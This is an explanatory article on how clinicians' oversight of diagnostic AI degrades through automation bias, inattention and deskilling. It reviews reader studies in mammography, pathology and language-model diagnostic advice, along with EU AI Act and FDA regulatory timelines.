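# How clinician oversight of diagnostic AI degrades and what sustains it

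## What does it mean for a clinician to oversee a diagnostic AI?

Diagnostic AI is software that takes a patient's medical data, such as a scan, a tissue slide or a written history, and returns a judgement about disease. Much of it works on images. It may draw a box around a suspicious area on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) that a radiologist is reading, or on the live video that a gastroenterologist watches while steering a camera through the colon. Hospitals seldom let such software decide alone. For a clinician, overseeing the AI means checking its output and having the power to overrule it before it affects a patient.

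Clinicians and diagnostic AI are usually used together because they fail differently, which *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a narrative review, calls diagnostic complementarity. Radiologists tend to miss things through fatigue, distraction or slips of perception, while software tends to fail on cases that are unlike its training data or depend on clinical context. Because these errors only partly overlap, the pair can do better than either alone, though the review warns that badly specified roles can lose this advantage. The result depends a lot on who looks at the case first and what they have already seen by then.

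### How hospitals combine the two

In the simplest arrangement, computer-aided detection (CADe) software marks suspicious spots, and the clinician sees the marks during the reading. The Prostate Imaging–Cancer AI Consortium tested AI assistance on prostate MRI with 61 readers from 53 centres, who assessed 360 examinations. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, the AI raised the readers' sensitivity (the share of diseased cases they called diseased) from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity (the share of healthy cases they called healthy) from 46.7% to 50.1%. Both gains are modest, and even with the AI the readers raised a false alarm on about half of the men without significant cancer. In routine use, once the marks are on the screen, nobody can tell what the reader would have concluded without them.

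Breast screening offers a different model, because some programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram. Ng and colleagues simulated using an AI as the second reader on more than 280,000 past examinations from two countries. A second radiologist read the mammogram only if the AI disagreed with the first radiologist. According to the radiology review, screening performance held up while the number of second human readings fell by up to 87%. But if the first radiologist and the AI both call a cancer normal, no second radiologist has a chance to catch it.

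A more cautious version adds the AI after two radiologists have finished. In a prospective study across several screening sites, an arbitrator reviewed any case that both radiologists had passed and the AI had flagged. The extra review found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, 83.3% of them invasive, with few additional recalls. In this arrangement the overseer only has to decide whether the AI's flag is right. A miss by the AI does little harm, because two radiologists have already read the images without its help.

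AI can also sort cases by risk before anyone reads them. One hospital used it to move CT scans with a suspected pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) up the queue, and the mean time to a report on the positive scans fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. Radiologists still read every scan, so they can still find a clot that the AI missed, but later. The same review describes a simulation with chest X-rays in which the average wait for a report on a collapsed lung dropped from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes, but the longest wait could grow unless the hospital added safeguards. Removing cases from the queue is a much bigger step than reordering them. Zając and colleagues interviewed 18 radiologists in Denmark and Kenya, some of whom imagined an AI that filters out normal films, with junior colleagues verifying them. If the juniors are too busy and nobody else opens those films, no clinician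 checks whether the AI was right to call them normal.

A language model consulted about a diagnosis is harder to classify. Suppose an emergency physician enters the history of a man with sudden chest pain that spreads to his back. The model ranks a heart attack first and a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, fourth. The model's only information about the patient is what she typed, so if she left out that his blood pressure differs between his arms, the ranking won't account for it. To check the ranking, she has to go back to the patient and work through the diagnosis herself, which is much of the work she wanted help with. Checking matters because blood thinners, which help in many heart attacks, can be disastrous for a patient with a torn aorta.

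### Counting the errors

Suppose a screening programme examines 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. The AI flags 54 of the cancers and misses 6. The missed cancers are false negatives, and the AI's sensitivity is 54 out of 60, or 90%. It also flags 497 of the 9,940 healthy women. These are false positives, and its specificity is 95%.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to any of this. A program that called all 10,000 examinations normal would be right 99.4% of the time but miss every cancer. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, makes the same point about bone marrow smears. The diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, depends on plasma cells, which may make up only 1 to 15% of the cells on the slide, so a model can score well on the other cells and still fail on the plasma cells.

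A radiologist who reviews the AI's output can make two kinds of error by following it. She makes an omission error if she passes over one of the 6 missed cancers because the AI did not flag it, and a commission error if she calls back one of the 497 healthy women because the AI flagged her. Both can come from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of examining the evidence oneself. A miss alone does not prove automation bias, since she might have missed that cancer anyway. Judging whether the AI influenced her requires knowing her unaided performance, which is how well she does the task with the AI switched off. Her catch rate is a separate measure, the share of the AI's errors that she detects and corrects.

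Say she would find 70% of the AI's 6 missed cancers if she read those films unaided. On average that leaves 1.8 cancers missed. Say that after seeing the AI's "normal" she finds only 40% of them. That leaves 3.6. The films are the same and so is her skill, and the number of women sent home with a cancer that the AI missed has doubled. (The full tally would be higher still, because she may also dismiss some of the 54 cancers that the AI flagged correctly.)

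It is tempting to skip all this and multiply. Suppose that, reading alone, she misses 15% of all cancers, or 9 of the 60. The AI misses 10%. Multiplying gives 1.5%, or 0.9 of a cancer, which sounds very safe. But the correct sum is

cancers missed by both = 60 × (share the AI misses) × (share the reader misses *among those the AI missed*).

Her overall miss rate can be used as the last term only if her chance of missing a cancer doesn't depend on whether the AI missed it. In practice it does, for two reasons. First, some cancers are hard for everyone, such as a small, faint tumour in dense tissue, which both the software and the radiologist can miss. In the example, her miss rate on the 6 cancers the AI missed is therefore 30%, not 15%, which raises the expected number missed by both from 0.9 to 1.8. Second, the AI's output influences her, which raises her miss rate on those films to 60%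 and the expected number to 3.6, four times the original estimate. Hiding the AI's answer until she has decided could remove the second doubling, but not the first.

Radiologists could in principle be unusually good at finding the cancers that software misses, in which case multiplying the two miss rates would overstate the danger. This is roughly what people hope for when they speak of complementarity. The observation that the errors "only partially overlap" does not settle the matter, since 0.9, 1.8 and 3.6 out of 6 are all partial overlaps. There is also reason to expect some shared error when experts label a model's training data. Gitau notes that a model trained on one annotator's labels learns that annotator's version of the standard, so its mistakes would probably look right to an overseer trained in the same conventions.

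Unlike in the example, nobody in a working clinic knows at the time which cancers the AI missed. Clinicians may find out months or years later, if the woman develops symptoms or a later screen detects the cancer. Scoring the AI is even harder in bone marrow reading, because experienced haematologists disagree about borderline cells and there may be no settled answer. A hospital therefore cannot look up its clinicians' catch rate in its records, but researchers can measure one by giving clinicians cases whose answers are already known.

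### Deference, inattention and lost skill

A radiologist working with an AI can miss the same cancer for different reasons. She may half-notice a shadow, see that the AI has called the film normal, and defer to it. She may have read 150 films since lunch, almost all of them healthy and correctly labelled, and no longer be looking as hard as she was at the start. Or she may have worked with the AI for a year, with little practice at finding faint tumours herself, and would now miss this one even when rested and working without the AI. The first is a bias in the decision, the second is a lapse of attention during the session, and the third is deskilling, a fall in unaided performance over months caused by using the AI. People tend to group all three together as "over-reliance".

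Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, make nearly the same distinctions between losing track of what is happening, deferring to the aid, and losing skill at the task. Their model concerns the loss of skill. They define verification capacity as the ability to detect a specified error without the automated checker, and they note that including a human reviewer in a plan does not show that the reviewer still has that ability.

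Each failure needs a different test. Measuring deference means comparing the same reader's performance on similar films with the AI on and off, close together in time. Testing attention means comparing performance at the start and end of a session, and checking whether a break restores it. Detecting deskilling requires comparing performance without the AI before and after months of use, and ruling out other changes over those months. Gan and Gan regard the colonoscopy study as the closest clinical evidence, but they caution that changes in effort or in the mix of patients could also have lowered unaided detection.

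Deference is easy to confuse with lost skill because both can grow over months. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes an expert who at first mistrusts the software but comes to rely on it too much as she grows familiar with it. Her catch rate would fall over the year even though her eyesight and training were intact, and a hospital that tracked only the catch rate might send her on a refresher course she did not need. Mistaking lost skill for deference is worse. If her unaided ability to find the 6 cancers the AI missed had dropped from 70% to 50%, she would miss 3 of them even if she never deferred to the AI. Switching it off would end deference at once, but it would not restore her skill, and it would remove the help that was compensating for the loss.

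### Legal requirements

The European Union's AI Act, which Gitau describes as classing diagnostic AI as high-risk, puts duties on both the maker and the hospital. Article 14 covers the system's design. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says the design should enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of their own tendency to automation bias. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* also says they must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system. Article 26, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires the organisation using the AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

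As of December 2026, neither article applies. The Act's rules were all due to apply by August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I. Medical devices fall under the August 2028 date, as Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) confirms. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, although makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A mammography AI that a private clinic installs in 2026 and leaves unchanged might therefore never come under Article 14. The Act's duty on staff training already applies, but the same regulation softened it from ensuring that staff are literate in AI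 to taking measures to support that literacy.

Even the 2028 date may not hold for diagnostic devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of medical device law that, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, would limit how far the AI Act applies to them. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal, the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society reports in *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing bodies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The reform is not yet law.

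Critics find gaps in the articles. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. That seems right for hospitals, where the length of the reading list may matter as much as the design of the display. Gan and Gan add that neither article specifies how overseers keep their competence once the AI does the routine work.

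The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device unless it meets four conditions that Congress set in 2016. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's non-binding guidance of 29 January, explains them. The software must not analyse medical images or signals; it must work with medical information about a patient or general medical knowledge; it must support a health professional's decisions; and it must let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software. Software that reads scans fails the first condition, and the guidance gives computer-aided detection as an example. The guidance does not cover how a radiologist should check such a device, because its purpose is only to clarify which software falls outside device regulation.

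The review condition matters most for tools that work on text. According to DocNotes' blog post *Clinical Decision Support* (2026), which discusses the 6 January version of the guidance that the current text replaced, software that lists possible diagnoses can escape device regulation, but software that detects stroke or sepsis from real-time data cannot. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that time pressure counts against an exemption because, in the FDA's view, clinicians making time-critical decisions may not have time to review the software's output independently. The law firm also lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address, so the status of a language model like the one in the chest-pain example is open to argument. If such a tool does qualify for an exemption, the clinician's review largely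 replaces the regulator's. However, the legal test is whether the maker intends the software to make that review possible, not whether busy clinicians carry it out or how many wrong suggestions they catch when they do.

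## How often do clinicians follow an image-reading AI that is wrong?

AI errors are rare in an ordinary reading list, so researchers who want to measure how often clinicians catch them collect or invent errors and mix them with cases the AI got right. In the mammography experiments, readers answered wrongly on between a third and four fifths of the cases where the software was wrong. Much of that range comes from differences in what each team counted as a wrong answer and what it compared the result with.

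### Early evidence

*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports one of the first experiments of this kind. It followed a British trial of an older CADe program, R2 ImageChecker, in which the program's marks on average neither helped nor harmed 50 readers of screening mammograms. The program had missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few to show how people behave when it fails. The 2004 experiment therefore used a new set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers, of which the program had missed 20. It had put no marks on 9 of those cancer cases and had marked the wrong place on the other 11. Twenty readers from the trial read the new set with the program's output and recalled (called back for further tests) only 52% of the women with cancer.

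To test whether the program had misled the readers or the cases were hard, the researchers gave the same films, without the program's output, to 19 other readers, who recalled 68%. The gap was widest on the 9 unmarked cancers, where readers with the program recalled 21% and readers without it 46%.

The team recruited the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so readers were not randomly assigned, which weakens the comparison. Readers with the program also did worse on the 10 cancers it had marked correctly, 81% against 90%. That difference was not statistically significant, but a correct mark is unlikely to make readers do worse, so the first group may have been slightly weaker readers. Subtracting those 9 points from the 25-point difference on the unmarked cancers still leaves 16 points. After six senior readers looked again, the team also concluded that six of the cancers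 were probably invisible on a mammogram. Without those six, the figures for unmarked cancers were 33% with the program and 54% without it.

Alberdi and colleagues offered two explanations. Readers may have searched unmarked films less thoroughly, or they may have seen something doubtful and dismissed it because the program hadn't marked it. The second habit is understandable because the program put about two marks on the average case, so a film with none was, in the readers' experience, probably normal. The readers also don't seem to have noticed that the program had become much worse. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed its usual share of cancers, about 30%, when it had missed two thirds.

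In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings on breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but no such product existed. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility (Sánchez, *Augmentation or erosion?*, 2026). Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

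Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and for very experienced ones 82.3% and 45.5%. The inexperienced group was also significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high.

The 60-point difference in the beginners' accuracy may overstate the harm from wrong advice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment compares wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice. If beginners would have rated 60% correctly on their own (an invented figure), wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right advice raised it by 20. Some wrong ratings also make no difference to the patient. In the Dutch screening programme, categories 1 and 2 both mean no recall and categories 4 and 5 both mean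 recall (Gommers, 2026, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*), so a radiologist can pick the wrong one of a pair without changing whether the woman is recalled.

### The 2026 eye-tracking study

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, avoided both problems by having the same people read the same mammograms with and without a real AI. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read them again with Lunit's commercial product, and an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The AI had missed the cancer on 14 of the mammograms, raised a false alarm on another 14, and been right on the remaining 32.

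On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The median reader found 10 of the 14 alone, but only 5 or 6 with the AI. This is a fall of 32 percentage points, or 45% in relative terms. Some reports, such as Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, understate it as 32 percent.

Surprisingly, the readers made fewer false recalls among the 14 healthy women whose mammograms the AI wrongly marked. Their median specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. Low suspicion scores may have reassured them, because the product scores each mark out of 100 and displays marks that score as little as 10, which the researchers still counted as false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring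 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall on that mammogram unaided, but only two did so with the AI.

The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. Everyone did the AI round second, so the order of reading could have contributed. Greater reluctance would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as observed, and part of the 32 points would then have little to do with what the AI displayed on those films. The 26 cancers that the AI flagged correctly can help test this, because a general reluctance should have reduced the readers' sensitivity on those as well.

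Alberdi and colleagues left open whether readers fail to look or look and dismiss what they see, and gaze data can help answer that. On cancers the AI missed, Taib's readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. On false alarms, their fixations were slightly shorter with the AI, at 0.54 seconds rather than 0.56. (AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but in the researchers' abstract they are for the false alarms.) Correct AI output did not change their gaze. Taib and colleagues, quoted by Hall, infer that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area and so left tumours undetected. The radiologist Filippo Pesapane goes further in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writing that the eye-tracking explained the mechanism.

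The differences in fixation rate look too small to explain the missed cancers on their own. AuntMinnie gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for films without marks. Over 25 seconds, 0.47 fixations per second comes to about 12 fixations, and 0.44 comes to 11. One fewer fixation seems unlikely to make readers miss four or five cancers out of 14, unless it was the one on the tumour, which a rate averaged over the whole film cannot show. It seems more likely that readers searched a little less and also judged what they saw differently.

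Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should set their products to miss fewer cancers, even if this causes more false alarms, because readers can dismiss those. They add that the number of marks should not grow, since readers took a median of 34 seconds over films with four or more. These two aims conflict because a more sensitive setting normally produces more marks.

### Ratings one category off

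AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes another experiment led by Pesapane, this time with subtler errors, at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations three times, at least a month apart, first alone, then with an AI's ratings, and finally with added heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, enough to make them wrong but still plausible. Adding the heatmaps roughly halved the radiologists' bias toward the AI's ratings.

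When the AI's rating appeared before the radiologist had decided, she followed a wrong rating in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When the rating appeared after her first decision, she changed a correct decision towards the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%). The team called this second effect anchoring-related revision bias.

Some of the 65 were probably errors the radiologists would have made anyway, since without the AI they were right on 86.2% of the examinations whose ratings the researchers had left unaltered. The differences by experience are also less certain than the percentages suggest. The least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong ratings that came first and the most experienced followed 30.0%, but each group had only two radiologists, so the difference is between 25 and 18 readings out of 60.

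### Reversals and pulled estimates in pathology

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) uses "anchoring" in a broader sense and studies it separately from automation bias. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. They worked under time pressure on half of the images. The AI was real, and about half of its estimates contained substantial errors, largely because many of the images differed from its training data.

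The team counted automation bias only when an expert had been right alone and switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Right and wrong depended on a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. Anchoring was any pull towards the AI's number, harmful or not. A common measure of the pull is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

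Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI's estimate is 40%, and she settles on 30%. She has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so her weight of advice is 0.5. If the true figure is 15%, she has crossed the 25% threshold in the wrong direction, and the case counts as automation bias. If she had instead moved from 40% to 50% after an AI estimate of 60%, her weight of advice would still be 0.5, but she would not have crossed the threshold.

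Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate carried nearly as much weight as the expert's own, and more under time pressure. Giving an adviser's estimate equal weight is sensible when the adviser is about as accurate as you and reached it independently, and the experts did become more accurate overall with the AI. The harmful reversals made up about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates. Time pressure did not make them more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

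The 7% from Rosbach and colleagues and Pesapane's 36% have different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all the AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, while Pesapane's team divided only by the readings with a wrong rating. If the AI's rating came first in half of the 1,200 readings that Pesapane's team did with ratings alone, the team's result on Rosbach's measure would be 65 out of 600, or 11%. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier studies in other medical fields that found 6% to 11% on that measure, so the two results may not be far apart.

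Some of the reversals would also have happened without AI. In the British trial of ImageChecker, readers saw the cases twice, once with the program and once without it. Their recall decisions differed between the two readings on about 28% of the cases, and Alberdi and colleagues could not rule out chance as the reason. The pathologists never made a second unaided estimate, so nobody knows how often a second look alone would have moved their estimates across the 25% line.

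### Where experience helps

Experienced clinicians seem much better at rejecting a false alarm than at finding what the AI missed. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries on 20 scans, with and without an AI. Inexperienced readers rated the sites of the AI's false alarms unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

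Taib's veterans likewise coped well with false alarms but lost nearly half their sensitivity on cancers the AI missed. This makes sense because a mark shows the reader where to look, and an expert can often see that nothing is wrong there. When the AI misses a tumour, there may be no mark near it, so the reader has to search the whole image. Wrong ratings are probably between the two in difficulty, since they don't hide anything but the reader has to reassess the whole image to reject them. Even the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment gave the wrong rating more often than the right one when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

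Clinicians do not always accept wrong ratings or diagnoses. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) describes a study in which wrong AI advice about skin disease did not mislead primary care clinicians, while people without medical training tended to accept it. However, the laypeople decided whether a mole was cancerous, while the clinicians listed possible diagnoses, and a single wrong suggestion may do less harm to a list. The study also found that the people who deferred most to the AI were the worst at the task without it, which probably holds more generally.

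*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with 223 physicians and nurses, who judged from photographs whether the skin around a wound had softened from moisture. Those who did well unaided also made more correct decisions with the AI. Their self-reported trust in AI made no significant difference.

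### Gains when the AI is right

In the same wound study, a correct recommendation multiplied the odds of a correct decision by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of being correct to 91%. A wrong recommendation reduced accuracy correspondingly, and the overall effect of introducing the AI was unclear. *The message matters*, a study of search for rare cancers, describes the same trade-off in earlier experiments. A correct CADe mark reduces misses, but when the software fails, readers miss more than they would without it.

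Whether the AI helps readers overall depends on how often it is right. Suppose it finds 90% of cancers and lowers readers' sensitivity by 32 points on the other 10%, as in Taib's experiment. That lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, so to break even the AI has to raise readers' sensitivity on the cancers it finds by 3.6 points (0.1 × 32 / 0.9). An AI that finds only 70%, roughly ImageChecker's rate in the British trial, would have to raise it by nearly 14 points. This could be why that trial found no average effect even though the program's errors seem to have done harm.

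A modern AI may well meet the lower bar. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them cancer cases, with and without a commercial AI. With the AI, the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader finds a random cancer more suspicious than a random healthy case, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither increase was statistically significant, though the one in sensitivity came close.

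In the same experiment, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area with the AI and 11.1% without it, and they spent 5.4 seconds looking at the tumour instead of 4.4. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which it is when the AI marks the right place. But a narrower search also makes a tumour easier to miss if the AI has not marked it.

Not every reader study finds a gain. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support lowered sensitivity by 7% but raised specificity by 28%, and reading time fell by 38%. As in Taib's experiment, the readers called back fewer women, both with and without cancer.

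The best evidence of benefit from real screening comes from Sweden's MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews. In the trial, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists in the standard way. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. If radiologists had followed the AI in missing large numbers of cancers, many of those cancers should have surfaced before the next screening round. Cancers that surfaced between rounds were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. These totals don't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught, only that the misses did not outweigh the gains.

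### How the test conditions affect the results

In the two experiments with wrong ratings, 30% of the test cases carried bad advice, and in Taib's study the AI was wrong on 28 of 60 films. A hospital would not keep a product that was wrong this often. The high error rate raises the number of mistakes readers make, but it should not raise the share of wrong advice they follow, and may lower it, because people who keep noticing mistakes become suspicious. Taib's readers also had little experience with AI. Radiologists who have seen a product be right for a year may well follow its errors more often than these volunteers did.

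The mix of patients also differs from practice. Half the women in Pesapane's and Gommers' test sets had cancer, whereas Gommers reports that radiologists in the Dutch screening programme found cancer in 0.72% of the women screened in 2024. People who expect to see cancer half the time call more things suspicious. Even without AI, the readers in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* had markedly higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the original screening assessments. So the experiments probably understate how readily a working radiologist accepts an AI's wrong "normal" and overstate how readily she accepts a false alarm. But she would also find fewer of the cancers the AI misses when reading unaided, so a wrong "normal" could make her miss fewer that she would otherwise have found.

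Experiments with altered or made-up ratings could understate or overstate how often clinicians follow a wrong AI. They may understate it because real software often fails on cases that are hard for the reader too, while an error that a researcher adds to an easy film should be easier to reject. But Pesapane's team chose small shifts because they were plausible, and some real errors are glaring, so the experiments could also overstate the problem. Falsely telling clinicians that the advice comes from an AI probably affects the result less. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

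No patient's care depended on these readings, which may have made it easier to go along with the AI. But the participants also knew that researchers would score their answers, and they had no patients waiting. The pathologists' larger errors under time pressure suggest that wrong AI advice could mislead clinicians more in ordinary work than in the experiment.

The size of the effect remains very uncertain. Taib's 32-point fall comes from ten readers and 14 films, and another 14 films might give quite a different number. Pesapane and colleagues treat their results as showing that wrong advice sways radiologists and that changing the display can reduce the effect, not as an estimate of how often it happens in screening.

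## Do language models mislead clinicians in a different way?

A CADe program marks where the radiologist should look on a mammogram but doesn't explain why. A language model returns a few confidently worded paragraphs that name a diagnosis or a drug and explain how it fits the patient's findings. It can also answer questions that no CADe program covers, such as whether to send a patient home, and its answers can take much longer to check.

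A language model's mistake can be harder to catch than a false mark on a scan, which a radiologist can often dismiss by looking at one spot for a few seconds. One case in an experiment by Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), reported in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, is a 68-year-old man who had a heart attack some years ago. His LDL cholesterol is slightly above target and his triglycerides, another blood fat, are very high. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave atorvastatin, a statin, a 70% chance of being the right drug and fenofibrate 30%. Its explanation included his correct test results, a comparison with the recommended levels, and an argument that statins come first in patients at such high risk. Every fact in the argument matches the case, so rereading the case would not expose an error. If the advice is wrong, the mistake is in which blood fat it puts first, and a doctor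 will only find that if she knows the guideline or looks it up.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

The most direct test of wrong written advice is a randomised trial in Pakistan by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. According to its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included critical evaluation of their output. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o (then about a year old), conventional sources, or neither. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

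Three other physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The mean score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

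Both differences are averages over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did no harm on the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about twice as large: 28 points in the score and 37 points in first-choice diagnoses. Scores also varied much more in the group shown the errors, which suggests that some physicians recognized the errors and others were badly misled.

Dratsch's mammography experiment also had no unaided group. The gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions was also 37 points for very experienced radiologists, and it was 60 points for beginners. The close match is partly luck, since the tasks have little in common, but it doesn't suggest that a written argument misleads doctors more than a rating on an image does.

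The physicians were free to ignore the model, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% in each group consulted it. Those who never opened the recommendations could not be misled by them, so the loss among those who did was probably larger than the average. Being free to ignore the model may not protect doctors much, because they are likely to consult it when they are unsure, which is also when they are least able to judge its advice.

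Every participant had taken the training, so the trial cannot show whether it reduced the harm, only that 20 hours of it did not prevent the harm. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, another trial with AI-trained physicians, tests an added prompt. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the model's age probably matters less here than in most studies because the researchers inserted the mistakes themselves. The result depends more on how believable those mistakes were.

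### Changing a decision after advice

Doctors can also fail by ignoring good advice, which may explain the results of *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024). In that trial, physicians with access to a language model did hardly better than those without it, though the model alone did much better. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning et al., 2025) then tested whether physicians would change a decision they had already made.

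Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor describing a weird, tired feeling and shortness of breath after a walk, then answered four multiple-choice questions about risk and treatment. They read a prepared response from GPT-4 after each of the first two answers and could question the model themselves after each of the last two. They could then revise their answers. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman.

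The physicians were clearly willing to change their minds. But they were randomized only by which actor they saw, and all of them received the AI's advice, so the trial does not show how much they would have improved by reconsidering their answers without it. It also provides little evidence about whether physicians catch the model's errors, because most of the improvement came on a question where the model's advice was right.

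That question was about what to do with the patient now. At first, only 12% of the physicians gave the correct answer, a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department, while 62% chose a stress test within two or three days. When Goh and colleagues repeated their prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test too. A physician who had chosen it would then have read a well-written argument for her own mistake, with no disagreement to make her reconsider. A radiologist also sees no disagreement when she and an AI both overlook a faint tumour, but the software doesn't give her reasons for overlooking it.

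Clinicians can question a language model, which they can't do with a mark. One physician in the trial asked why a particular drug was not the right answer, and another asked the model to confirm a belief about a drug to avoid. Such questions can reveal what an argument depends on, but the same model produces the replies, so they are not an independent check.

### Does a good explanation hide a bad answer?

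Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. Khanna and colleagues came close to such a test. They gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 prescribing questions each, with advice from GPT-4o that was right 73% of the time. Half the students saw only the recommendation, and half also saw the model's reasons. The students divided 100 points among five drugs before and after seeing the advice, and earned money for accuracy.

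When the advice was right, adding the reasons raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. When it was wrong, the reasons lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Since the advice was usually right, the reasons still helped on average:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points

But they made the errors harder to catch and left students more confident even when the advice was wrong. Khanna and colleagues argue that this happens because the model writes reasons to fit whatever answer it gives, so its explanations for wrong answers are as polished as those for right ones. A human colleague with a weak case is more likely to hesitate or hedge.

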